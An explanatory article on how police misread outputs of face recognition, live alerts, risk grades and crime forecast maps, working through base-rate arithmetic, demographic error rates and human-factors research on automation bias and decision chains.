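# How police misread the outputs of automated systems they do not understand

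## What do automated systems show police officers, and why can officers not see behind it?

Police forces use software to search photographs for a face, score people by risk, forecast where crime will happen, raise alarms and, more recently, draft reports. The officer sees the system's output, such as a row of photographs with numbers beside them, a colour next to a name or a message on a handset. An officer may stop, search or arrest somebody because of this output, usually without seeing how the software produced it or knowing what would make it wrong. Writers on algorithms call this opacity.

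An officer misreads an output by taking it to mean something different from, or more certain than, what the system computed. This can happen even when the software works perfectly. For example, a program that compares two photographs measures how similar they are, and an officer who concludes that they show the same man is adding an inference that the program did not make. Officers are tempted to add a different inference to each of the main kinds of output.

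| Output | What the system computes | What an officer may read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Face candidate list | Which stored photographs look most like a picture of an unknown person | The culprit is on the list, probably at the top |
| Live face alert | That a passing face resembles a watchlist photograph more than a set amount | The wanted person has just walked past |
| Personal risk grade | A points total or estimated probability drawn mostly from police records | This person is dangerous |
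| Crime forecast map | Places where past crimes make new ones of the same type more likely | A crime is about to happen here, and the people here are suspects |
| Gunshot or weapon alert | That a sound or a shape resembles gunfire or a weapon | Somebody fired, or this person is armed |
| Number-plate hit | That the characters in a picture of a plate equal an entry on a list | The driver is the person police want |
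| AI-drafted report | Likely wording, generated from a recording or notes | A record of what happened |

### Faces, grades and maps

A search of still images compares a probe image, the picture of the unknown person, with a gallery of named photographs. The software returns a candidate list of the gallery faces most similar to the probe, in order of similarity. Someone must first set the number of faces to return and the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach to be listed, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind Britain's Police National Database. Without a threshold, the search returns a full list for any probe. Clare Garvie, who studies police face recognition and advises defence lawyers, pointed out in a 2021 affidavit that a search can return a long list with high scores even when the person sought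 is not in the gallery. Some American lists run to a few hundred faces. Garvie cites a New York police document in which the person police eventually charged ranked 319th.

According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, operators in forensic work identify faces by selecting from the list; the technology itself does not "recognise" them.

Live facial recognition software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity score passes a threshold, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the guidance for forces in England and Wales. In *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, Sonja Jessup described a demonstration that London's Metropolitan Police gave the BBC with her photograph on the watchlist. The officers' handsets bleeped, two pictures came up, and the match scored 0.7, above the threshold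 of 0.64. The force says that it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and got 10 false alerts, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). These figures give the rate of false alerts per face scanned, so they do not show how likely a particular alert is to be right.

The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* distinguishes three things that the word "match" can refer to. The software produces only the first, an alert, which is a score above the threshold. An alert becomes a true alert when someone determines that the two images show the same person, and a confirmed true alert only after an officer has engaged with the individual and established who they are.

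Risk grades carry less information than their colours and ranks suggest, and sometimes a different kind of information. Chicago's police kept a Strategic Subject List that ranked people with a criminal record by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting or killing, as attacker or victim, so a high rank could belong to someone likely to be shot. Yet *Layered Opacity*, by Winters, recounts a city inspector's finding that the department's scores had begun to appear in the narrative sections of arrest reports as a justification for the arrest. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office gave people points for arrests and suspected offences, and extra points for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes both that scheme and the London Gangs Matrix, a police database that graded people red, amber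 or green for their likelihood of gang violence. Before 2019, roughly 38% of the people on the Matrix had a risk score of zero. People on it were still more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although nobody has shown that the listing was the cause.

Forecast maps are about places. PredPol, which Los Angeles police used until 2020, took the type, location and time of past crimes and marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet where theft of or from vehicles was more likely during a shift. It relied on the finding that one crime tends to be followed for a time by similar crimes nearby. The calculation used no information about the people inside the box. Another system, Risk Terrain Modeling, scores places by physical and social features that create opportunities for crime. It does not predict when a crime will occur, so an officer who treats its map as a schedule for tonight's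 patrol has misread it.

### Error, misreading and use outside the design

The harm that follows a bad output comes from three separate failures, not only from "the algorithm," and they need different fixes.

The simplest kind of error is a system error, in which the software does its own task badly. For example, it ranks the wrong face above the right one when both are in the gallery, or it reads an 8 on a number plate as a B. How often this happens depends on the settings. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, with about 180,000 photographs in the gallery and no threshold for how similar two faces had to be, the right face came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a strict threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches for people missing from the gallery, but it found only 91.9% of those who were in it.

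A misreading occurs when the software has done its task but the reader misinterprets the output. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found a police report that called an uncorroborated face recognition result a "100% match", and another in which police said that the software let them "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief. According to the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, an Indiana detective obtained an arrest warrant by stating that they had used Clearview AI, a commercial face search, "to positively identify" a suspect. No face search produces a positive identification.

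The remaining failure is using a system in conditions it was not built or tested for. The near-perfect result above came from sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Real probe images typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media, according to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. (The Star reports that the Metropolitan Police considers CCTV stills too inaccurate for its live watchlist.) The US National Sheriffs' Association's white paper *Facial Recognition* includes pictures of a screen and noisy photocopies among the defects of probe images. Garvie's Flawed Face Data documents that New York detectives searched with a photograph of a Knicks basketball player who resembled their suspect, and police records show that agencies may also submit artists' sketches. Some officers paste a stranger's open eyes or closed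 mouth onto the suspect's face. The algorithm gives the borrowed features the same weight as the real ones, so the search is partly for somebody else. For live systems, British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) warns that a crowded zone can bring more false alerts and more missed people.

The failures combine when a blurred probe image produces a poor ranking and a detective who doesn't know about the blur treats the top-ranked face as a suspect. A more accurate algorithm would mainly improve the rankings, and would not stop anyone from writing "100% match".

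### Why the officer cannot look inside

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning models at the scale at which people use them. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but all three sources of opacity are also present in police work.

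Winters describes developers who claim trade secrets so broadly that even the agency using a tool often cannot see how it works, and governments that accept restrictive contract terms and withhold records. This secrecy hides what a careful reader of a risk grade would want to know: which factors count, how much each one weighs, and what research supports using them.

Garvie reports that face recognition systems may show a score as a percentage ("Match 96.03%"), a whole number out of an unknown total ("535.000"), stars or in some other form. A detective who sees 535.000 cannot tell whether it is high. One who sees 96.03% is likely to think its meaning is obvious, which is worse, because a similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person. When Garvie wrote, the United States had no certification requirement for the analysts who review candidate lists. A working group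 drawn largely from law enforcement recommends at least six months of full-time training under a mentor, but agencies do not have to follow this recommendation. Experience with one product also does not carry over safely to another. There is no scientific consensus on what constitutes a match, as a press report in the AI Incident Database notes, and vendors vary widely in how many faces they show and how close the resemblance has to be.

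The complexity of the model is a separate source of opacity, which neither disclosure nor an ordinary training course would remove. A face recognition program tuned on many other faces turns a photograph into a template, a long row of numbers. The individual numbers do not stand for anything an officer could check against the picture, such as the width of a nose. Even an engineer with full access to the code would struggle to explain why one pair of faces scored 0.7 and another 0.6. People tend to overestimate how much this complexity matters for risk grades. Winters observes that criminal justice tools rarely use complex machine learning and that some just tally a series of inputs. Anyone given the rules could work through a points scheme like Pasco County's with a pencil. When such a grade is opaque, somebody has chosen to keep it that way or has not bothered to explain it.

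Police organisation adds to the opacity, because the officer who acts on a face search often did not run it. This fits the broad definition in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, which also counts a system as opaque when people cannot easily understand how its result figures in a decision. According to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested*, a Michigan State Police examiner ran a search for Detroit detectives and sent them an "Investigative Lead Report". Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, relied on a sheriff's office for what Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) describes as a 93 percent match. In a Maryland case, the ACLU (2026) says, a corporate investigator supplied the lead to the detective.

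Information can be lost each time a search result is passed on. The person who ran the search may have seen the whole candidate list, the scores and the quality of the probe image. An email may carry only one photograph and a name, and a radio call only the name and a description. In a criminal complaint that Garvie examined in her affidavit, a lieutenant had run the search and a detective had compared the faces. The complaint gave no information about the quality of the probe image, any editing, the algorithm, the scores, the defendant's place on the list or either officer's training. A judge who read it could not have worked out how strong the match was, and it isn't clear that the detective could have either.

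### From raw data to court

An officer who cannot check an output can either look for other evidence or trust the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it. The officer is seldom the only person who faces this choice, because an output passes through a sequence of people and systems, called the decision chain, before a defendant appears in court. Garvie divides a face search into six steps, from choosing the probe photograph to confirming the result. The chain has nine stages when it is extended to the other kinds of output and continued through to court.

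1. Capture: a camera, a microphone or an officer filling in a form produces the raw data.
2. Input: someone chooses which image or records to use, and perhaps edits them.
3. Computation: the software compares the input with a gallery, a watchlist or past cases.
4. Display: the threshold, the length of the list and the format of the score determine what appears on the screen.
5. First reading: an operator or analyst picks a candidate, dismisses an alert or accepts a grade.
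6. Relay: the result goes to an investigator or a patrol officer.
7. Confirmation: the investigator looks for further evidence, or shows a photograph to a witness.
8. Police action: officers stop, search or arrest someone, or apply for a warrant.
9. Court: a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer deal with the result, if they learn that a machine had a part in it.

The stages vary in how long they take and how many people they involve. In a retrospective search in Britain, a trained operator checks the candidates and passes a possible match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. The whole process can take weeks. With a live alert, everything from display to police action happens in the time it takes a person to cross a station concourse. Under British Transport Police policy, officers will not act on an alert alone, and an operator or an officer on the spot decides what to do,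 weighing the conditions and their own experience. A risk grade can stay in a database for months and influence every encounter with the person it describes.

Each added stage in a face search is, in theory, another chance to catch a mistake, but it can also introduce one. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* concludes that the algorithm and the human steps may compound each other's mistakes. Whether later stages catch mistakes depends largely on whether the people there know how little the earlier stages established. Most American agencies call a face match an investigative lead, meaning it justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. Few define how much further inquiry is enough, and Garvie (2023) writes that in many cases the match has in practice been the primary or only evidence of identity.

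The label does reliably shift responsibility from one party to another. The ACLU reports that Clearview's contract with a Louisiana agency required officers to do further research to verify identities, but police there got an arrest warrant on the search result alone. The Michigan report stated in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification, and according to Techdirt, the state police still maintain that investigators did nothing wrong. A vendor can point to the contract, the agency that ran the search to its disclaimer, the detective to the search, and the judge to the detective's sworn statement. An accountability gap exists when such a chain leads to harm and nobody can make any person or body in it answer for it.

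## What does a "93% match" tell an officer?

In December 2023 a sheriff's sergeant in Florida emailed a detective that a face recognition search had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to a man named Robert Dillon, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the lawsuit Dillon brought after his arrest. The number is a similarity score, which means that the software rated two photographs 93 on a scale its developer chose. It is not the probability that Dillon was the man in the picture, although most people would read it that way.

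An officer cannot tell from a 93% score alone how likely the match is to be right. The officer would also have to know how many photographs the software searched, how often strangers score that high, how good the probe image was, and how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery.

### From a photograph to a ranked list

Before comparing any faces, the software has to find the face in the probe image and locate the eyes, and it can get this wrong. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind Britain's Police National Database, 28 probe images gave results that looked odd. In some, the software couldn't find the eyes, and in others it had picked out a small face in the background. The testers could fix this by marking the eyes by hand and running the search again.

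A neural network then converts the face into a template, the long row of numbers described above. Its developers have trained it to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. A common way to compare two templates is to treat each as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The developer may then rescale the result, for example into a percentage.

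In the simplest design, the software makes this comparison for every photograph in the gallery, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and shows the top of the list. A gallery of 10 million photographs requires 10 million comparisons. Some products use an index to avoid making every comparison.

Scoring scales differ from product to product, as described above. Even within one product, a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. Some developers also adjust each score based on the other faces in the gallery. In NIST's toy example, this adjustment raises the leading candidate's score from 9.810 to 10 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.626 to 5.026, although the photographs are the same.

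### Why the score is not a probability

NIST states that similarity scores cannot be understood as probabilities of a match. For example, a search for one man might return two different people, with scores of 93% and 91%. If these were probabilities, there would be a 184% chance that he was one of the two.

Identical twins also show that a match score measures similarity, not identity. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers happened to include a pair, and when the software compared one twin with the other, the scores fell in the range typical for two photographs of the same person. The software never mistook one for the other, because each twin's own photograph scored even higher.

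The score also doesn't measure whether the culprit is in the gallery. If he isn't, every candidate is wrong. NIST says that police searches have historically had no threshold, which gives them a false positive rate of 100% for people missing from the gallery. The top scores may be a bit lower when the culprit is missing, but an officer who sees only one list has nothing to compare them with.

The vendor Clearview AI warns on its own website that its results are "indicative and should not be considered definitive", according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio appeal.

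### An illustrative search of 38.5 million photographs

The arithmetic below shows how much a score and a probability can differ. It uses the gallery size of FACES, a Florida police system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint. The other numbers are assumed for illustration.

Suppose the software wrongly scores a stranger's photograph above the threshold once in a million comparisons. Suppose also that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the gallery and, if he is there, a 90% chance of scoring above the threshold. For simplicity, assume each photograph shows a different person.

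The software compares the probe with 38.5 million photographs, so on average 38.5 innocent people score above the threshold. The expected number of culprits above it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Over many such searches, about 1% of the candidates above the threshold are culprits (0.45 in 38.95). If the false match rate is one in 100 million instead, the average number of innocent people falls to 0.385, and about 54% of the candidates are culprits.

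| | One false match per million comparisons | One per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people above the threshold, on average | 38.5 | 0.385 |
| Culprits above the threshold, on average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a random candidate above the threshold is the culprit | About 1% | About 54% |
| Chance that the top-ranked candidate is the culprit, at best | About 45% | About 72% |

A detective will usually look at the top-ranked candidate rather than a random one, which helps a lot because a real match tends to score higher than a lookalike. The last row of the table assumes that the culprit ranks first whenever he passes the threshold. That assumption is generous, although the right face did rank first almost every time in the National Physical Laboratory's test with sharp photographs. In the first column, some innocent person nearly always passes, so the top candidate is right only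 in the 45% of searches where the culprit also passes. The figure rises to 72% in the second column because many of the searches that miss the culprit return nobody.

If half of the culprits aren't in the gallery and the software always names somebody, the top candidate is wrong at least half the time, no matter how well the software ranks candidates.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and shows why the probability is so low. In the first column, the culprit passes the threshold 90% of the time if his photograph is in the database, and any given stranger passes one time in a million. A pass is therefore 900,000 times more likely for the culprit than for a stranger. But before the search, the odds that any particular photograph showed the culprit were about 1 to 77 million. Multiplying those odds by 900,000 gives about 0.012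 to 1, or roughly a 1% chance that a photograph that passes shows the culprit.

The same score, from the same software and the same two photographs, could be excellent evidence in a search of a smaller gallery. If the gallery held only 1,000 people, with the same 50% chance that the culprit was one of them, the expected number of innocent people above the threshold would be 0.001. A candidate above the threshold would then be the culprit 99.8% of the time.

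This calculation assumes that false matches increase in proportion to the size of the gallery. NIST cautions that this is true of many algorithms, but that others keep their false alarm rate roughly flat as the gallery grows. An officer would have to know which kind the force had bought to tell whether the calculation applies.

On good photographs, the best current software also makes far fewer false matches than one in a million comparisons. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for leading algorithms, at a setting where one search in 1,000 for a person who isn't in the gallery returns a match. NIST's largest test now uses a gallery of 12 million identities, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says its software came first in it. An algorithm that held the one-in-1,000 rate in a gallery of that size would make about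 one false match in 12 billion comparisons, if the comparisons were independent. A detective with a mugshot-quality probe and a threshold that strict should take a result very seriously, but a detective with a still from a shop camera and no threshold may see the same kind of number on the same kind of screen.

### An illustrative live alert

With live face recognition, the false alert rate is usually the number people misread. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and gives one false alert for every 6,000 faces not on it. These figures are again illustrative.

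The camera produces 9 true alerts and about 17 false ones, because each of the 99,990 people who are not on the list has a one-in-6,000 chance of setting it off. About 35% of the alerts are therefore correct. An officer who hears "one false alert in 6,000" and treats each alert as almost certainly correct will be wrong nearly two times out of three.

The mistake is to swap two conditional probabilities. The chance that someone who is not on the watchlist triggers an alert is one in 6,000, but the chance that someone who triggers an alert is not on the watchlist is about 65%. Statisticians call this transposing the conditional, and in court it is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. It is easy to commit here because almost everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alerts. NIST notes that with watchlists in general, tens of thousands of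 people may pass in a day, hardly any of them are on the list, and bystanders suffer the consequences of false positives.

British forces report much lower false alert rates than one in 6,000. The Metropolitan Police figures given earlier, 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces, come to about one in 300,000. At that rate, the example would produce 9 true alerts and, on average, a third of a false one, so about 96% of alerts would be right. If only one person on the watchlist walked past instead of ten, that share would fall to about 73%, with no change in the software.

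ID Tech's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) describes an even lower false positive rate. Over 22 deployments the system scanned more than 353,000 faces and gave 173 positive alerts, and the National Physical Laboratory's evaluators reported no false positives. At a rate of one in 6,000, there would have been about 59. Zero errors in 353,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 118,000, which would still be very good. Officers intervened 143 times, so some of the other alerts presumably count as correct because somebody compared two pictures, without checking who the person was.

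These results depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) also tested the Metropolitan Police's software, both live and retrospective. Computer Weekly quotes its finding that false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that the software then falsely identified more Black subjects than Asian or White subjects. A force that lowers its threshold to catch more wanted people changes what every later alert means, and the officer with the handset may not know the threshold has changed.

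Published accuracy figures can be misread in the same way. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia's software had correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a 12-million mugshot test. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Police National Database test, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the gallery. Both figures measure how often the software finds people who are in the gallery, but a reader who overlooks that condition may mistake them for the share of its matches that are correct.

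### Poor photographs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates it reports to the photographs, which were mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Real probe images are often much worse, and a poor image changes what a score means.

If the culprit's face is blurred, turned or in shadow, its template matches the template of his mugshot less closely. His score drops, but the lookalikes' scores may not. He may still rank first, with a score no better than strangers get, or he may fall down the list and leave a stranger at the top. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, even in its own collections, the right person might rank first but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but the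 problem remains if the image is bad enough.

False matches occur even with high-quality portraits, according to NIST. The agency made this point in reply to critics who said its tests used images that were too clean, though it accepts that its images don't cover every possible defect. Poor image quality reliably makes the software miss more people, but it can raise or lower the number of false matches, depending on the algorithm. NIST says researchers don't yet fully understand this effect.

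The National Physical Laboratory notes that image quality can shift the scores of both true and false pairs. An officer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a few points for blur, and a force may have to reset its threshold for the kind of picture it is searching with.

### The same score for different faces

The laboratory's test of the Police National Database software also shows that the same score can mean different things for different people. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

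| Threshold | Right person found, when in the gallery | Somebody wrongly listed, when not in the gallery | The same, for White men | The same, for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

If half of the people police search for are in the gallery, and the right person always ranks first when present, a top candidate scoring above 0.70 is correct about 92% of the time when the probe shows a White man. When it shows a Black woman, the figure is about 58%. The software found both groups almost equally well when they were in the gallery, but it mistook one Black woman for another more often than it mistook one White man for another.

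The figures for Black women come from photographs of only 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But at a threshold of 0.80, the difference between Black women and Black men (9.9% against 0.4%) was much too large to be explained by chance.

The real gallery is also about a hundred times bigger. According to the Home Office, it holds some 19 million custody images, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. If false matches grew in proportion to the gallery's size, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 20%. This is a crude estimate, since the software may not scale that way and the real gallery has a different mix of faces. Still, nobody should assume that the laboratory's percentages apply to a live search.

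The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". But it also gives a hit rate above 99% for the setting police use, and in the laboratory's results the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where false positives and the gap between groups begin to rise.

A looser setting gives detectives more names to work with, so forces had a reason to prefer it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects. By the arithmetic above, many of the extra names would have been wrong.

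Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* also reports that the police database uses a 2020 version of the software, which the developer has updated several times since. The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm that forces can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

NIST finds large differences between products. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, while another's rate for any group was at most three times its rate for East European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap. Age also matters. One algorithm, set to produce about one false match in 33,000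 comparisons, produced one in 16,000 when comparing Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other, and one in 72 when comparing Nigerian women over 65.

A group can have a high false positive rate even if few of its members are in the gallery. NIST illustrates this with an imaginary gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that falsely matches women once in 100,000 comparisons and men once in 10 million. The chance that a search returns a false match is approximately the rate for the person's sex multiplied by the number of people of that sex in the gallery, which is about 20% for a woman's face and 0.8% for a man's. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, so the officer sees the same score, or the same alert, in both cases.

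The National Physical Laboratory calculated that whom police search for can contribute more to imbalance in false matches than the algorithm's bias does. If searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, with no threshold, White men would make up 47% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list, because police would be searching for so many White men.

### What "high risk" means

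A risk grade has the same base-rate problem as a similarity score. The problem is harder to notice in a grade, which looks easier to read because it is a word instead of a number.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to grade defendants, including by their risk of violent reoffending. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, based on where their points total falls in a comparison group. Scores of 8 to 10 count as high risk, so a "high" rating means the person is in roughly the top 30% of that group. If everyone in the group became half as violent, roughly 30% of them would still be rated high risk.

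*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, reports what happened to people scored in Broward County, Florida. Of 1,986 people whom COMPAS graded medium or high risk for violence, 389 (about 20%) were charged with a new violent offence within two years, compared with about 8% of the 4,468 people graded low.

The grade carried some information, since people in the upper bands were about two and a half times as likely to face a new violent charge. But an officer who took "high risk" to mean "this person will be violent" would have been wrong about four times out of five. Taking "low risk" to mean "safe" would also have been a mistake, as 347 of the 736 people later charged with violence, almost half, had been graded low. Charges are an imperfect measure of violence, though, because some violence never comes to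 police attention and some charges are unfounded.

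## Does misreading grow as more of the process is automated?

The arithmetic behind a face match or a risk grade is not hard, but an officer can do it only if someone supplies the numbers. Systems that automate more of the work often show their users fewer of those numbers. This suggests that, in general, the more steps a system performs and the less its users understand those steps, the more likely they are to misread the result.

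The claim concerns both how automated a system is and how opaque it is, and these can vary independently. The degree of automation is how many of the steps from gathering information to choosing an action a machine performs instead of a person. A program that adds up points automates very little, yet it may be that nobody outside the vendor knows what the points are for. A speed camera that measures a car's speed, reads its plate and triggers a fine automates nearly everything, and most drivers understand it well enough. So evidence that people cope badly with highly automated systems doesn't show that they cope badly with opaque ones.

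Crime forecasting shows why the claim is plausible. In *Algorithmic prediction in policing*, Moses and Chan (2018) reviewed the theories and techniques behind software that maps where future crime is likely, and identified the assumptions it relies on. One concerns accuracy. The others are that the future will resemble the past, that the variables the software leaves out are irrelevant, and that some kinds of information, such as location, matter more than others.

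Suppose burglars hit one street four times in a month, and police catch them on the last occasion. A program that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes will keep marking the street as risky because it doesn't account for arrests. The officer who made the arrest knows to discount the warning, but an officer on loan from another district, who sees only a box on a map, does not.

A crime analyst who sticks pins in a paper map makes the same assumptions, so automation alone does not create them. But an analyst who leaves an arrest off the map has had a chance to think about that choice, and a colleague can ask her why she made it. With software, a developer makes the choice once, for every user, before any officer sees a result. Moses and Chan add that decisions based on these algorithms steer police towards some responses and away from others. For example, a map of risky places lends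 itself much more to sending a patrol car than to fitting better locks.

### What a machine can take over

Human factors is the study of how people such as pilots and plant operators work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the field a common way to describe automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, because they held that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. They divide the work into four stages. The police examples in the table are illustrations.

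| Stage | What the machine does | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters raw information | A camera system picks out the faces in a crowd |
| Information analysis | Combines the information into an assessment | Software scores each face against a watchlist, or grades a person's risk |
| Decision and action selection | Proposes or chooses what to do | Software assigns a patrol car to a box on the map |
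| Action implementation | Carries out the choice | A system issues a speeding fine with no officer involved |

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. A machine that helps choose an action may list several options, select one and carry it out unless a person vetoes it, or act without any human review. The degree of automation rises with the level, the number of stages automated, and how late in the process those stages come.

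Researchers can rank some systems by how automated they are, but they have no common scale for all of them. A forecasting program that sends patrol cars to the boxes it marks on a map is more automated than the same program when it only prints the map. But nobody can say whether an excellent face-matching program that leaves every decision to the officer is more automated than a crude program that assigns patrols, because the first does more at an early stage of the process and the second does more at a late stage. The general claim that misreading grows with automation therefore has a clear meaning only when it compares systems that can be ranked.

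Live face recognition falls between analysing information and proposing a decision. The software collects and analyses faces, and force policy leaves the decision to a person. But when a handset bleeps and shows a wanted man's picture as somebody who looks like him walks past, the alert is very close to a recommendation to stop that person.

### Why watching a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people struggle to catch a machine's mistakes. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and step in if it goes wrong.

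Part of the trouble is that people's attention lapses. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an officer could tick a box to confirm having compared two faces without paying attention to them.

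Skill is another problem, because knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and an operator who mostly watches gets little of either. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Something similar may happen with very accurate police systems. By the Metropolitan Police's own count, its live cameras give so few false alerts that most officers who work with them have probably never had to reject one.

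Police get even worse feedback on forecasts and risk grades. If a patrol goes to a marked box and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared a burglar away. Babuta and Oswald make the same point about individuals in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a briefing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. When a tool marks someone as a risk, police typically intervene, so nobody can know what the person would have done otherwise. An officer could therefore use risk grades for ten years without finding out how accurate they are.

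The operator also has no clear standard to check the machine against. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". An operator can check the details only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that a person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

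This last argument fits face matching much better than it fits a simple points scheme, which an officer with the rules can check by hand. It also assumes that the machine is better at the task than its user, and an officer who has worked the same streets for years may doubt that this is true of a crime map.

Bainbridge mentions one contrary result, a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. So people don't always rely on a machine that they find hard to check.

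### Eighteen experiments

If the explanation is right, people should do better with a more automated system while it works and worse when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

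Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and then by how well people did with them, recording a tie wherever the difference in performance was not statistically significant. The statistic Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

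| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people judged it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. The pattern was much stronger in the few experiments where the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action, which averaged +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. A likely reason is that people who still have to choose what to do must keep track of the situation. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the data, and they found only six such experiments, so the −0.90 is weak evidence on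 its own.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to police is that performance after a breakdown meant how well people did the job by hand once the automation had stopped. An officer who misreads a face match does so while the system is still running and has just produced an answer.

The awareness measure is closer to misreading, since it counted people who followed wrong advice or overlooked a problem that the machine had not flagged. Its results were more mixed, with awareness falling as automation increased in five of the experiments, staying the same in four, and rising in two.

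Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Two critics later tested the effect with trained professionals in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant, and reported no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulation tested a fault in the plant, a stuck valve, rather than a failure of the automation. The computerised procedures that helped the operators kept working, so it would be no surprise if better help made them better at dealing with the valve. They add that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the operators' ratings of how far they felt out of the loop followed the predicted trend. They accept, however, that it is still unsettled whether the effect extends to complex real work.

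These experiments don't test the part of the claim about opacity, because they varied how much the machine did and not how well people understood it. Tatasciore et al. (2024) did vary understanding, in a simulated task with uninhabited vehicles. People who saw more of the reasoning behind the machine's advice used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster, and trusted it more.

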